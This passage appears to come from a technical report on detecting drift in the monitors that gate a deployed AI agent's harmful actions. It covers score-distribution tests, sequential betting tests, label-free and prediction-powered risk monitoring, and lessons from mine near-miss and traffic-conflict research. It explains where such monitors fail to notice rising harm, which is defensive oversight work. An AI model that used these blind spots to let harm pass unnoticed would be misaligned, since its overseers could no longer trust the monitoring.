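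A monitor that uses only these inputs and scores receives the same data whether or not the update happened, so it detects the drift no more often than it raises false alarms. More of the same data or a better statistic can't help. To detect the drift, the operator needs true labels or an assumption that connects the inputs to harm. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, note that the assumptions behind label-free methods are hard to validate.

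The drift is invisible only because the log omits what changed. If the operator records the storage tool's version with each call, the update appears as a change in the inputs. The operator still needs a label to learn that the new version does more damage.

### Measuring how far the scores have moved

The population stability index (PSI), a measure used in credit scoring, compares the shares of cases in a fixed set of bins. If bin i held a share pᵢ at launch and holds qᵢ now,

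PSI = Σ (qᵢ − pᵢ) × ln(qᵢ / pᵢ).

*A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023) gives the convention that a value below 0.1 means no substantial change and a value of 0.25 or more means a substantial change. The table applies the formula to harm scores.

| Score bin | At launch | Now | Contribution to PSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 90% | 85% | 0.0029 |
| Medium | 9% | 13% | 0.0147 |
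| High | 1% | 2% | 0.0069 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.0245 |

The index is about a quarter of the usual alert level, although the riskiest bin has doubled. Suppose the bins cover the allowed actions from the example week. The high bin then holds the 10,000 highest-scoring actions, including 40 of the week's 50 misses. If the bin doubles and the same fraction of it is harmful, the gate allows about 40 more harmful actions a week. If only the high bin grew, at the expense of the low one, it would have to exceed 6% of allowed actions before the index reached 0.1.

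The fixed alert level also does not account for the amount of data. *A critical review* explains that the index value chance alone can produce falls with the sample size and rises with the number of bins. With two samples of 100 actions in ten equal bins, the index exceeds 0.1 in about four out of five comparisons even if nothing has changed. With a million independent actions a week in three bins, it exceeds 0.000012 by chance in only about one in 20 comparisons. At that volume almost any change is statistically significant, so the operator has to decide which changes matter. A simple remedy is to chart the high bin's share on its own.

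Another common measure, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic, is the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. In the table, the share of scores in the low bin falls by 5 percentage points, while the share in the low and medium bins together falls by only 1 point. The KS statistic is therefore at least 0.05, and the largest gap across these bins is at the harmless end of the scale. That gap would be the same if the high bin had not grown. The operator needs roughly 1,500 scores from each period to distinguish a gap of 0.05 from chance in a single comparison.

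*Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) tested a KS monitor on 800 simulated streams, which combined four safety classifiers with five kinds of shift. The monitor compared the most recent 100 or 200 scores with a fixed reference. In 86.8% of the streams, it raised an alarm after the shift began and raised none on a matching stream without a shift. With a window of 100 scores, the average delay before an alarm was about 40 inputs.

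This is much easier than the problem most operators have. The shifted streams contained mostly harmful prompts and the reference contained harmless ones, so Leong says the monitor detected a constructed change in scores, not a loss of accuracy. In the example week, doubling the number of harmful requests would bring them to only 0.2% of traffic, so most windows of 100 actions would contain none. False alarms were also 5.4 times as common on mixed traffic like a real service's, unless Leong recalibrated the monitor on it.

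A distance measure can also be applied to embeddings, the lists of numbers in which a language model represents a text. This can detect a new kind of request even when its scores are ordinary, but it still measures change rather than harm. Podkopaev and Ramdas demonstrated the difference with a conformal test martingale, a method that accumulates evidence that new data no longer resemble the old. They tested it on two slowly drifting data streams, one where the drift barely affected a classifier's accuracy and one where it reduced accuracy substantially. The method responded much the same to both, even though it used the true labels.

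The operator can still run distance measures on all traffic, because they take little compute, and can use the results to choose which cases reviewers check. If the high bin has doubled in size, for instance, the operator can draw more of the next audit sample from it.

### Tests that remain valid however often one looks

An ordinary statistical test with a 5% false-alarm rate achieves that rate only if it is run once, on a sample whose size was fixed in advance. If an operator runs it on each week's new data, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95⁵² ≈ 93%, even if nothing changes. Retesting all the data collected so far also increases the chance of a false alarm, but more slowly. Podkopaev and Ramdas simulated streams in which nothing changed, using an ordinary bound designed to be wrong 10% of the time. The share of streams with a false alarm stayed within 10% when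 they checked the bound once, but soon rose well above that when they recomputed it as data arrived.

A test that is valid at every moment limits the chance of *ever* raising a false alarm. If the limit is 5% and the risk has not risen, the chance of an alarm is at most 5% over the whole time the test runs, even if the operator checks after every label.

One way to build such a test is to treat it as a series of bets. An imaginary gambler starts with a capital of 1 and, with each new label, bets that the harm rate has gone up, at odds that are fair if it has not. If the rate has not gone up, no betting strategy makes a profit on average, and the chance that the capital ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The operator raises an alarm when the capital reaches 20.

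In the example week, 0.4% of the 10,000 highest-scoring allowed actions are harmful, and this rises to 1.6% after recall falls to 80%. If each harmful label multiplies the capital by 4 and each harmless label by 0.988, the average multiplier at a harm rate of 0.4% is 0.004 × 4 + 0.996 × 0.988 ≈ 1, so the bet is fair. At 1.6%, the capital reaches 20 after about 340 labels on average.

An operator who labels 2,000 of these actions a week gets the alarm in just over a day. The small operator, with a hundredth of the traffic, has 100 such actions a week. If it labels all of them, it gets the alarm in three to four weeks on average. It would wait five weeks on average to see a single harm, which would be only weak evidence of drift.

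The calculation assumes that the operator knows the healthy rate exactly. Leong's betting test used an average estimated from 500 scores, though Leong notes that the guarantee requires the true average. An operator with only an estimate should bet against the upper end of its margin of error, which delays the alarm.

### Tracking risk with true labels

Podkopaev and Ramdas turn this idea into a general monitor. It works in four steps:

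1. The operator chooses a loss between 0 and 1 for each decision, such as 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, and a tolerance ε for how much the average loss may rise.
2. From labelled data collected while the system worked well, the operator computes an upper confidence bound U on the original average loss.
3. As new labels arrive, the monitor updates a lower confidence bound L on the average loss since monitoring began. This bound is valid at every moment.
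4. The monitor raises an alarm when L exceeds U + ε.

The null hypothesis is that the average loss since monitoring began has never exceeded the original average by more than ε. If that is true, the chance of ever raising an alarm is at most δ, which the method divides between the two bounds. The method assumes that the observations are independent and that the labelled cases are representative of the traffic. It makes no assumption about the kind of drift, so it can detect concept drift. Labels may arrive late or in batches, but each day of delay adds a day to the detection time.

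In one experiment, Podkopaev and Ramdas trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits and then distorted the images in three ways. They tested for a 10% rise in errors, in batches of 50 images, and repeated each test 50 times. Only shifting the digits within the image consistently raised the alarm. That distortion looks like the mildest of the three to a person, so an operator judging by eye would have got the result wrong. In a second experiment, they added fog to photographs and tested how often a classifier's set of candidate labels contained the right one. Only the heaviest fog was consistently harmful.

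Zhang and colleagues later measured how long the method takes to raise an alarm when it receives one label per step. On images with increasing noise, the average loss crossed the permitted limit at step 600 and the alarm came at about step 800. On a language model answering increasingly difficult questions, the loss crossed the limit at step 280 and the alarm came at about step 530.

#### Choosing the loss and restarting the test

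The overall error rate is a poor loss for a harm gate. In the example week, the gate makes 9,050 false blocks and 50 misses, an error rate of 0.910%. After recall falls to 80%, the rate rises only to about 0.925%. If the gate let every harmful action through and its false blocks stayed the same, the rate would still reach only about 1.0%, so a test that tolerates a rise of one percentage point would never raise an alarm. A better loss is 1 for a harmful action and 0 for a harmless one, measured among the highest-scoring allowed actions, where harm is common enough to count.

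The average since monitoring began also reacts slowly to a late change. Suppose a gate's miss rate is 5% for 40 weeks and then rises to 20%. If each week counts equally, the average takes another 20 weeks to reach 10%. The betting test has a similar weakness, because the gambler loses most of the capital during a long healthy period and has to win it back.

As a remedy, Podkopaev and Ramdas describe starting a new test at every time point and raising an alarm when any of the tests does. This ensures that the average wait for a false alarm is at least 1/δ observations, but it no longer limits the chance of ever raising one. For an average of at least 100,000 labels between false alarms, the capital has to reach 100,000 instead of 20. In the example, the degraded gate's capital reaches that level within about 1,170 labels on average, which takes about four days for the large operator and almost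 12 weeks for the small one.

Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, also use bets, but they monitor the risk at each point in time rather than its average since the start, which is better suited to detecting sudden failures. They acknowledge that such a monitor provides little information about the future because it relies on so few assumptions about the next shift.

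### Replacing labels with predicted errors

True labels are often late or expensive. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) replaces them with the output of a second model, trained to predict how large the main model's error is on each input. Predicting the error can be easier than the main model's task if the errors are concentrated in a few recognisable groups.

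The second model's predictions were poor in their experiments, explaining less than 30% of the variation in errors. They therefore used it only to separate large errors from small ones. On labelled data, they chose a cutoff for what counts as a large error and another above which the predictor flags a case. They searched for the pair that caught the most large errors while keeping false flags below 20% of all flags. During deployment, the monitor counts flags and estimates

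share of large errors ≥ share flagged now − share flagged wrongly in the labelled data,

with a margin for sampling error. The null hypothesis is that the average share of large errors has not risen by more than the tolerance.

Suppose the predictor flagged 10% of the labelled cases, 8% correctly and 2% wrongly, and now flags 16% of the traffic. By the formula, at least 14% of current cases have large errors. This depends on the method's main assumption, that wrong flags are no more common in deployment than in the labelled data. If a harmless new tool has raised wrong flags from 2% to 8%, the true share of large errors has not changed and the alarm is false. Amoukou and colleagues tested the assumption on their own data, and it held only about half the time, although most violations were smaller than one percentage point.

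They tested the method on house prices, bicycle rentals, credit applications and health surveys, removing some groups from the training data and gradually bringing them back. The method detected 83% of the harmful shifts, and 11% of its alarms were false. A simpler version that averaged the predicted errors detected 67%, and 41% of its alarms were false.

They also tested natural shifts in US census data. For each state, they trained a model on 2014 data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, then applied it to other states and years. On average, the alarm came 427 observations after the shift began, and 1.9% of alarms were false. But the method detected only 48% of the harmful shifts. These results come from the variant that tests whether large errors *that the predictor flags* have become more common. The variant that tests all large errors detected fewer shifts.

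The assumption about wrong flags protects against false alarms, but nothing guarantees detection. In the storage tool example, the assumption holds because wrong flags do not increase, but the total number of flags does not increase either, so the monitor raises no alarm. Training the predictor is also hard when harm is rare. An audit of the example week finds about 8 misses among 2,000 high-scoring actions, so a year of such audits would provide only about 400 misses to train on.

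*Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2025) extends label-free monitoring to models that keep adapting during deployment. Its assumption is somewhat weaker, because it allows wrong flags to increase as long as errors the monitor misses offset the increase. In the noisy-image test by Zhang and colleagues, this method had not raised an alarm by the end of the experiment.

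### Correcting many predicted losses with a few true ones

Zhang and colleagues combine the two approaches in prediction-powered risk monitoring. A labelling model, such as a language model acting as a judge, predicts the loss on a large number of unlabelled cases. Reviewers label a small random sample, and the difference between their labels and the predictions corrects the estimate:

estimated loss = η × (average predicted loss on unlabelled cases) + average of (true loss − η × predicted loss) on labelled cases.

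The weight η determines how much the estimate relies on the predictions. Suppose η = 1 and the judge predicts that 4% of 1,500 unlabelled actions are harmful. On 100 labelled actions, it predicts 5% but reviewers find 9%. The corrected estimate is 4% + (9% − 5%) = 8%. Any bias in the judge affects both groups equally and cancels out on average.

The null hypothesis and alarm rule are those of Podkopaev and Ramdas, with this estimate in place of the average of the true labels. The limit on false alarms holds even if the judge is bad, but it requires independent cases, at least one true label per step and a value of η that depends only on earlier data. The labelled cases must also come from the same traffic as the unlabelled ones. Labels from user complaints would break this condition, and an audit sample that favours high scores needs weights to correct for how its cases were selected.

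In the experiments, each step had one labelled case and 15 unlabelled ones, and the method normally allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm. A stricter limit would make the delays longer than those in this table.

| Task | Limit crossed | Alarm with true labels only | Alarm with predictions added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy images | Step 600 | About step 800 | About step 760 |
| Language model answering questions | Step 280 | About step 530 | About step 500 |

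The predictions shortened the delay by 20% on the images and by 12% on the questions. The choice of judge had a larger effect. When Zhang and colleagues compared several judges on the question task, the alarm came on average at step 509 with a small open model and at step 450 with GPT-4.1, which cut the delay by about a third compared with true labels alone.

The gain may be smaller for rare harms. Suppose a judge catches 80% of the harmful actions in the high-scoring group and wrongly flags only 1% of the harmless ones. Because harmless actions are much more common in that group, about three quarters of the judge's flags are wrong. With 15 unlabelled actions for each labelled one, its predictions reduce the variance of the estimate by only about 18%. The corrected estimate can also fall below 0 or rise above 1, and this wider range loosens the confidence bound. With a weak judge, the method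 can be slower than using the labels alone.

### Drift in language models and agents

#### Embeddings and model updates

Some safety classifiers take a language model's embeddings as input. When the developer updates that model, the same text can produce different embeddings, and the classifier then receives data unlike any it was trained on. In *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on the embeddings of online comments, half of them toxic. They then simulated an update by adding noise to the embeddings of 2,000 other comments kept for testing. Before the noise was added, the classifier ranked a random toxic comment above a random harmless one 85% to 90% of the time. With the noise, this fell to about 50%, no better than chance. Its average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73, and it made 72% of its errors with a confidence above 0.8.

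The noise was probably much larger than the paper suggests. Sahoo and colleagues equate a noise level of 0.02 with a rotation of about 1 degree. But by their formula for random noise, adding that amount in each of 896 dimensions gives a total length of 0.02 × √896, or about 0.6, which turns the embedding by about 31 degrees. They also caution that real updates may cause a different kind of drift. The experiment therefore does not show that an ordinary update would make a classifier stop working. Still, it shows that average confidence is a bad measure of accuracy, because the drop to 0.73 would look moderate on a drift chart even though the classifier had stopped working.

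Sahoo and colleagues recommend retraining the classifier with every model update and testing it on fresh labels. At a minimum, an operator can hold back a new model version until the estimator passes a test on stored labelled actions.

That precaution fails if a provider changes a hosted model without changing its name, because the version field in the log stays the same. To detect such a change, the operator can run the estimator on the same stored actions every night and compare the scores. Language models can give slightly different scores to the same input, so the operator should first repeat the test several times to learn the normal variation. The operator can also run a fixed set of tasks through the agent to look for changes in the agent's model.

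#### Tools and memory

An agent's behaviour also depends on its tools and what it remembers from earlier sessions. In *Beyond Component Testing*, Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues (2026) reviewed 262 papers on testing agents and related systems. They warn that behaviour can drift with memory, updates and changing workflows, but only 14 of the papers were mainly about whether test results remain valid over time. There is therefore little evidence on how often this drift occurs or how much it raises risk.

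A new tool is easy to notice because its name appears in the log for the first time. If the operator computes the PSI by tool, a new tool also makes the index infinite, because its share was zero at launch. A tool that keeps its name but changes its effect is more dangerous, as the storage example showed. The nightly test cannot detect this change, because the estimator gives the stored deletion the same score as before and the stored label is still "harmless". Operators should record a version or fingerprint of each tool's code and description. When either changes, reviewers should relabel the stored actions that use that tool.

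#### When the error predictor drifts too

An error predictor can fail for the same reason as the estimator it monitors. If both use the same embeddings, one update to the embedding model can disrupt both. If both learned from the same reviewers' labels, neither has learned about harms that those reviewers overlooked. Suppose the estimator starts to miss an unfamiliar kind of harm and the predictor also treats those actions as ordinary. The gate might then allow 200 harmful actions a week instead of 50, while the predictor flags the same number of actions as before.

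Giving the predictor a different base model and different training labels makes a shared failure less likely, but the operator can't confirm this without true labels. With prediction-powered monitoring, drift in the predictor slows detection but does not bias the estimate, as long as reviewers keep labelling a random sample. The same labels can reveal the drift. If disagreement between reviewers and the predictor rises from 2% of the sample to 6%, the predictor may need retraining even if the estimated risk has not changed.

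## What mining and road traffic records show about near misses as predictors

Accident records from mines and roads cover many years and thousands of sites, so they can help show whether near misses rise before harm does. Mines have to report some dangerous events even if nobody is hurt, and traffic researchers can measure how close two vehicles came to colliding. Researchers can then compare these near misses with the deaths or crashes at the same sites.

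### Heinrich's ratio

In 1931, the safety researcher Herbert Heinrich concluded from about 50,000 workplace incidents that there were 29 minor injuries and 300 near misses for every major injury. Yorio and Moore (2018), in *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle*, distinguish two claims that safety managers have drawn from this ratio. One is that the ratio is fixed, so an employer who counts 600 near misses can expect two major injuries. The other is that near misses and major injuries have similar causes, so removing the causes of near misses also prevents injuries.

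Either claim can be true without the other. Near misses and injuries may rise together only because people are working more hours, even if their causes differ. They can also share a cause without occurring in a fixed ratio. In the example week, the gate's errors lead to nine near misses for every harm, but that ratio falls to one to one if the later safeguards weaken.

Nobody can check Heinrich's numbers, because his original data are no longer available and his categories were too broad to reproduce. Later research is divided on whether minor and serious incidents occur in a fixed ratio and whether they share causes. According to Yorio and Moore, several studies found a steady proportion between the two, but a study of medication errors found no fixed ratio. Research on British railways found that near misses and accidents had similar causes, while another study found that fatal and lesser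 accidents had different causes.

### Near misses and deaths in US mines

US mines must report certain events to the federal Mine Safety and Health Administration even when they cause no injury. These include unplanned roof falls, hoisting equipment failures and fires that burn for more than 30 minutes. Using records from 2000 to 2012, Yorio and Moore treated such reports as near misses and tested whether they predicted deaths at the same mine in the following year. *Heinrich Revisited* (Moore, Yorio and colleagues, 2020) describes the same study for the mining industry and gives the number of mines as 27,466 (the earlier paper has 27,446).

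The researchers counted a mine's year as a fatal event if at least one person died, so a disaster with 29 deaths counts once. There were 668 fatal events, or roughly one for every 300 years of a mine's operation. They then fitted a logistic model,

ln(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁ × (near misses in the previous year),

where p is the probability of a fatal event. Each extra near miss multiplies the odds of a fatal event by e^b₁, the odds ratio. Because fatal events are rare, this is almost the same as multiplying the probability. A second version of the model also included the other types of incident and the logarithm of the hours worked.

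In *Lagging or leading?* (2020), Yorio, Haas and colleagues repeated the analysis for 24,910 mines and 413 fatal events between 2006 and 2017, adjusting only for hours worked. The table gives the odds ratio for each additional incident, with its 95% confidence interval.

| Incident in the previous year | 2000–2012, unadjusted | 2000–2012, adjusted for hours and other incidents | 2006–2017, adjusted for hours |
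|---|---|---|---|
| Near miss | 1.08 (1.04–1.12) | 1.02 (1.01–1.03) | 1.03 (1.01–1.05) |
| Injury without lost days | 1.19 (1.12–1.26) | 1.01 (0.98–1.04) | 1.04 (1.01–1.07) |
| Injury with lost days | 1.10 (1.07–1.14) | 1.01 (0.99–1.02) | 1.02 (1.01–1.03) |
| Permanently disabling injury | 6.63 (4.84–9.09) | 1.37 (1.05–1.82) | 1.13 (0.83–1.54) |

Near misses predicted fatal events in every version, which supports watching them. But the two studies are not independent, since both cover 2006 to 2012 and many of the same mines. The effect is also small. At 2% per near miss, a mine with ten more near misses than usual has a 22% higher chance of a fatal event the next year, an increase from about 0.3% to 0.4%. That might help a regulator choose which of several thousand mines to inspect first, but it would give the manager of a single mine little warning.

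The warning was also slow to appear. Yorio and Moore found no effect when they tried to predict deaths from incidents in the preceding months instead of the preceding year, because most months had no incidents. An AI operator with few near misses has the same problem if it looks for a signal in weekly counts.

The results do not support a fixed ratio. Yorio and Moore calculate that about 83 near misses predict as much additional risk as one disabling injury. But odds ratios multiply, so the correct number is ln 6.63 / ln 1.08, or about 25, from their unadjusted results and about 16 from their adjusted results. The pattern also depended on how the researchers defined severity. With the official categories, injuries that led to lost working days predicted deaths less well than injuries that didn't. When the researchers grouped mines by total days lost instead, risk rose steadily with severity.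 However, they chose the group boundaries after trying several, which makes this pattern weaker evidence. An operator can avoid this problem by setting its severity codes before looking at the outcomes.

### Exposure and type of mine

Hours worked were the strongest predictor of a fatal event in the 2006–2017 study. In the earlier data, the adjusted odds ratio for hours implies that doubling the hours raises the odds of a fatal event by about 70%, as much as 27 additional near misses. Larger mines tend to have both more hours worked and more near misses, which explains much of why the increase in odds per near miss falls from 8% to 2% after adjustment. Moore and colleagues treat the two figures as upper and lower bounds, because hours worked can also affect the number of near misses, and adjusting for them may hide part of a real effect.

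Mine size does not fully explain the link between near misses and fatal events, since mines reported 1.21 near misses per 200,000 hours in the year before a fatal event, compared with 0.18 in other years. But neither study adjusted for the type of mine. Almost half of the mines dig sand and gravel, usually from open pits, which have no roof to fall. Since most reported near misses are roof falls, a high count may only indicate that a mine is underground. The type of task had a similar effect in the *SAFETYDRIFT* experiment and may account for most of the monitor's success there.

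The models also combine two comparisons: between mines with many near misses and mines with few, and between good and bad years at the same mine. Someone monitoring one AI system needs the second comparison. If coding agents have more near misses and more harms than customer service agents, that doesn't show that a coding agent becomes more dangerous in a week when its near misses rise.

### Reports after a death

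Yorio and colleagues also tested whether fatal events predicted later near misses and injuries. In the year after a fatal event, mines reported 1.67 times as many near misses (1.25 to 2.22), after adjusting for hours worked. Injuries rose by only 8% to 21%, depending on the type, and each of these increases in injuries could be due to chance.

The researchers attribute the 67% to miners being more likely to report near misses after a death. This is plausible, because an injured worker is harder to leave out of the records than a roof fall that hit nobody. But mines where people die may have more near misses every year, so part of the 67% could be a preexisting difference between mines.

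If deaths do increase reporting, near misses can look like better predictors than they are. In the 2000–2012 data, 69 mines had more than one fatal year, and these mines accounted for 163 of the 668 fatal events. Some of their near-miss reports may have been a response to one death, and would then count in the model as warnings of the next. Neither study used earlier deaths as a predictor of later ones.

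An operator of an AI system should expect the same effect after a publicised incident, so it should check any rise in staff reports against its random audits.

Because of how incidents are reported, lower counts can also go with more deaths. Yorio and colleagues cite research on commercial aviation in which more reported incidents went with fewer deaths. In construction, attempts to push low injury numbers close to zero went with a greater likelihood of deaths, and in most US states a high rate of fatal injuries went with a low rate of non-fatal ones. One explanation is that pressure to show good numbers encourages people to hide problems. If an AI company gives teams bonuses for having few near misses, they may leave some unreported.

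### Different causes

Moore and colleagues list the ten most common causes of near misses and of deaths, and these lists cast doubt on the claim that the two share causes.

| Cause | Share of near misses | Share of deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Roof fall | 73.2% | 8.8% |
| Hoisting | 13.5% | Not in the top ten |
| Powered haulage (trucks, conveyors and similar equipment) | 0.4% | 28.9% |
| Machinery | Not in the top ten | 18.8% |

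Based on the study's totals of 22,140 near misses and 772 deaths, roof falls had about 240 reported near misses for every death. Powered haulage had only about 95 near misses in total, but about 220 deaths. A company that divided its safety budget according to its near misses would spend most of it on roofs and almost nothing on haulage.

The law requires a mine to report a roof fall that hurts nobody, but not a truck that narrowly misses a worker, so the records can't show how rarely trucks come close to hitting someone. The mismatch therefore reflects the reporting rules more than how accidents happen. It also leaves the claim of shared causes untested here, because there were too few deaths from each cause to run the models separately. Yorio and colleagues cite an analysis of 23,000 serious incidents which concluded that minor events are informative about severe ones only within the same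 category of hazard.

AI systems can have the same mismatch even if the operator finds every near miss. Suppose that 44 of the 50 harmful actions allowed in the example week are file deletions, and backups prevent the loss in 43 cases. The other six are messages that disclose private data, and four of them cause harm. The totals are still 45 near misses and 5 harms. If the gate then allows twice as many of these messages, near misses rise from 45 to 47, while harms rise from 5 to 9. A chart of total near misses would barely show the change. The operator should therefore count near misses and harms separately for each type of harm, bearing in mind that types with no later safeguard produce few near misses or none.

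### Extrapolating from near collisions to crashes

Traffic researchers often assess junctions that have only one or two crashes a year. They can observe many more traffic conflicts, in which road users approach each other and risk colliding if neither changes course. The usual measure of danger is the time to collision, which is how long two vehicles would take to collide if both kept their current speed and path. Unlike a disengagement, it does not depend on a driver's decision to intervene.

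Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with rare extremes, can be used to estimate crashes from these measurements. Cavadas, Azevedo and colleagues (2018), in *Road safety of passing maneuvers*, point out that it doesn't require crash records or a fixed ratio of near collisions to crashes. The method models how quickly conflicts become rarer as they get more dangerous, then extrapolates to a time to collision of zero, which is a crash.

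For conflicts beyond a chosen threshold, the curve usually has the form of a generalized Pareto distribution. If Y is the number of seconds by which the time to collision falls below the threshold, then

P(Y > y) = (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ).

The scale σ describes how far conflicts typically go beyond the threshold. The shape ξ determines how quickly the most extreme ones become rarer. If ξ is negative, no conflict can go more than σ/|ξ| beyond the threshold.

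Suppose a junction has 200 conflicts a week with a time to collision below 1.5 seconds, and σ is 0.5. A crash occurs when y reaches 1.5, so y/σ = 3.

| Shape ξ | Chance that a conflict ends in a crash | Expected crashes per week |
|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 0.7¹⁰ = 2.8% | 5.6 |
| −0.2 | 0.4⁵ = 1.0% | 2.0 |
| −0.3 | 0.1^3.33 = 0.05% | 0.09 |

The number of conflicts and the scale are the same in every row, but the estimates differ by a factor of about 60. At a shape of −1/3, the limit is exactly 1.5 seconds and the formula predicts no crashes.

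In practice, researchers estimate the scale and shape together, and errors in one partly offset errors in the other. If they fit a scale of 0.5 and a shape of −0.2 to one week's 200 conflicts, the standard approximation for large samples gives a 95% range of roughly 0.8 to 5.5 crashes a week. A year of data would narrow this to about 1.8 to 2.4. Both ranges cover only sampling error and don't account for any change in the curve between the observed conflicts and a crash.

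#### Choosing the threshold

A threshold that is too lenient lets in ordinary encounters that do not follow the formula, while one that is too strict leaves too few conflicts for a stable estimate. Yue, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian hierarchical non-stationary hybrid modeling for threshold estimation*, note that researchers often judge the threshold by eye from a graph or use a rule of thumb, such as taking the most extreme 10% or 12% of conflicts. Their method estimates the threshold along with the rest of the model and lets it vary with traffic conditions. At three junctions in Surrey, British Columbia, it gave more accurate crash estimates than the older methods.

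Analysts can check any threshold by repeating the estimate with a stricter one. If the formula holds below 1.5 seconds, it must also hold below 1 second, with the same shape and a scale of σ + 0.5ξ. For the middle row of the table, the new scale is 0.4, and about 66 of the 200 conflicts remain. Each has a 0.5⁵, or 3.1%, chance of ending in a crash, which again gives 2.0 crashes a week. If a stricter threshold changes the estimate by much more than sampling error would explain, the extrapolation is unreliable.

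### Checks against recorded crashes

A basic check is whether places with more near collisions also have more crashes. *Measuring Braking Behavior Using Vehicle Tracking and Camera-to-Satellite Homography Rectification* (2026) describes an earlier study that compared hard braking with 4.5 years of rear-end crashes at eight junctions with traffic lights. The two had a strong rank correlation, especially for braking more than 400 feet before the stop line. Busy junctions tend to have more of both, so traffic volume could explain part of the correlation.

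In *From Lagging to Leading* (2026), Google researchers compare hard braking recorded through Android Auto, Google's software for cars, with police-reported collisions on individual road segments in California and Virginia. Their model takes account of road type, speed, slope and nearby ramps. They argue that hard braking is a good proxy for risk, and that data on it are much easier to obtain across a whole road network than crash records.

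In *A General Measure of Collision Hazard in Traffic*, Antonsson (2024) disagrees, arguing that acceleration data don't correlate with risk because they contain no information about other road users. His company, Streetscope, has applied for patents on a competing measure. The study of eight junctions is evidence against the strongest form of his claim, although he is right that a driver can hit something without braking. Even a strong correlation across places would not meet the formal criteria for substituting near misses for harm.

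#### A test in a driving simulator

Cavadas and colleagues tested whether extreme value theory could predict the number of collisions, not just where they were more common. In a driving simulator, 100 people completed 1,287 overtaking manoeuvres on a two-lane road and had 9 head-on and 2 rear-end collisions. The researchers left the collisions out of the data and fitted an extreme value distribution to the most dangerous moment of each remaining manoeuvre.

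For manoeuvres with a time to collision below 1.5 seconds, the best models predicted a 2.0% chance of a head-on collision, and the actual share was 1.9%. For rear-end collisions, the prediction was 0.33% and the actual share was 0.41%, an error of about 18%.

These errors are small, but there were few collisions. The 95% confidence interval around the actual head-on share runs from 0.7% to 3.1%, so a prediction half as large would also have fitted the data. For rear-end collisions, the researchers chose how to process the data partly because it improved the prediction, which makes the test less independent. Drivers in a simulator also know that a crash can't hurt them, so they may drive differently than they would on a road.

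#### A test at five junctions in Leeds

Liu, Prato and Markkula (2026), in *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts Using Machine Learning-Based Microsimulation*, simulated conflicts because they wanted a method that could assess a junction before it is built. They used a machine learning model trained on human driving to simulate five one-hour runs of traffic at each of five junctions in Leeds, then compared the predicted crash frequencies with police crash records from 2021 to 2023.

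When they fitted each run separately and averaged the results, all five predictions fell within the 95% confidence intervals around the recorded crash rates. The average error was 0.61 crashes a year, which is large given that the junctions averaged only 1.1. The intervals were wide because they were based on just 17 crashes. A guess of 1.2 crashes a year for every junction would also have fallen within all five, with an average error of 0.65. That guess depends on knowing roughly how many crashes to expect, but the model's predictions did not require this. The model also correctly identified the junction with the most crashes, predicting 4.25 a year against 2.67 recorded.

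The predictions depended heavily on how the researchers combined the data. At one junction with one recorded crash a year, averaging the five fits gave 1.79 crashes a year, while a single fit to the pooled data gave 0.01. Pooling gave a slightly lower average error, 0.56, but only three of the five predictions fell within the intervals. The paper's formula also scales the crash probability by hours of observation rather than by the number of conflicts, so it may not reflect how often conflicts occur at each junction.

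Using the simulated crashes directly was far less accurate, implying 47,304 crashes a year at the junction that recorded 2.67. The driving model had learned from many near collisions but very few crashes, so its near collisions were much more realistic than its crashes. A rule-based driving model with default settings matched the real traffic volumes, but its crash predictions were all either zero or statistically invalid. An AI operator who simulates harmful incidents could have the same problem, because a simulation can reproduce the normal volume and type of requests without reproducing how near misses turn into harm.

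#### Data from automated vehicles

Automated vehicles record the movements of everything around them, which provides plenty of data on near collisions. Anis, Zhou and Lord (2025), in *Learning from geometry-aware near misses to real-time COR*, used such recordings from 28 sites along a boulevard in Miami. They measured how close vehicles came to each other and to kerbs and medians, then applied extreme value theory to estimate the risk at each site. Their model scored between 0.75 and 0.89, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

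The study defines crash risk as the chance that the time to collision falls below a critical value, so a good score does not by itself show that the model predicts recorded crashes. The recordings also mostly describe the surrounding traffic, so they do not test whether an automated vehicle's own near misses predict its crashes.

### Measuring severity without the harm estimator

To extrapolate from near misses to harm, an AI operator needs a measure of how close each event came to harm, like time to collision in road traffic. The harm score is the wrong choice if the estimator that produces it may be failing, even though the log already contains it.

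In the junction example, suppose a faulty sensor adds 0.3 seconds to every time to collision. Only about 106 of the 200 conflicts would then appear to be below 1.5 seconds, and those would look milder than they were. With a true shape of −0.2, the predicted number of crashes would drop from 2.0 to 0.34 a week, although the junction would be as dangerous as before. A harm estimator that had started to underestimate harm would make the forecast falsely reassuring in the same way.

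The severity measure should therefore come from a source other than the harm estimator. Suppose a storage system keeps deleted files for 30 days before erasing them permanently. If an agent wrongly deletes a file and the owner restores it on day 27, the margin is three days. This margin comes from the storage system's records and reaches zero when the file is lost. The records also include restored files that the harm estimator scored as safe, so the estimator affects neither the measurement nor the choice of cases.

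Reviewers' severity codes can't be used for this because they describe how bad the loss would have been, not how close it came, and because four levels are too few to fit a curve. Time to collision measures closeness but not severity. Antonsson notes that it is zero for any collision, whether one car nudges another or hits it at 70 miles per hour. Similarly, the number of days left before erasure can help predict how many files will be lost, but not how valuable they are.

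The same margin can also be safe in one setting and dangerous in another. Jiao, Calvert and colleagues (2024), in *A Unified Probabilistic Approach to Traffic Conflict Detection*, explain that a time to collision of three seconds may be dangerous on a motorway but not when a driver is slowing for a junction. Similarly, three days left may be plenty for a team that checks its files every morning but very little for a customer who checks once a month. Fitting one curve to both groups could give a misleading forecast for each.

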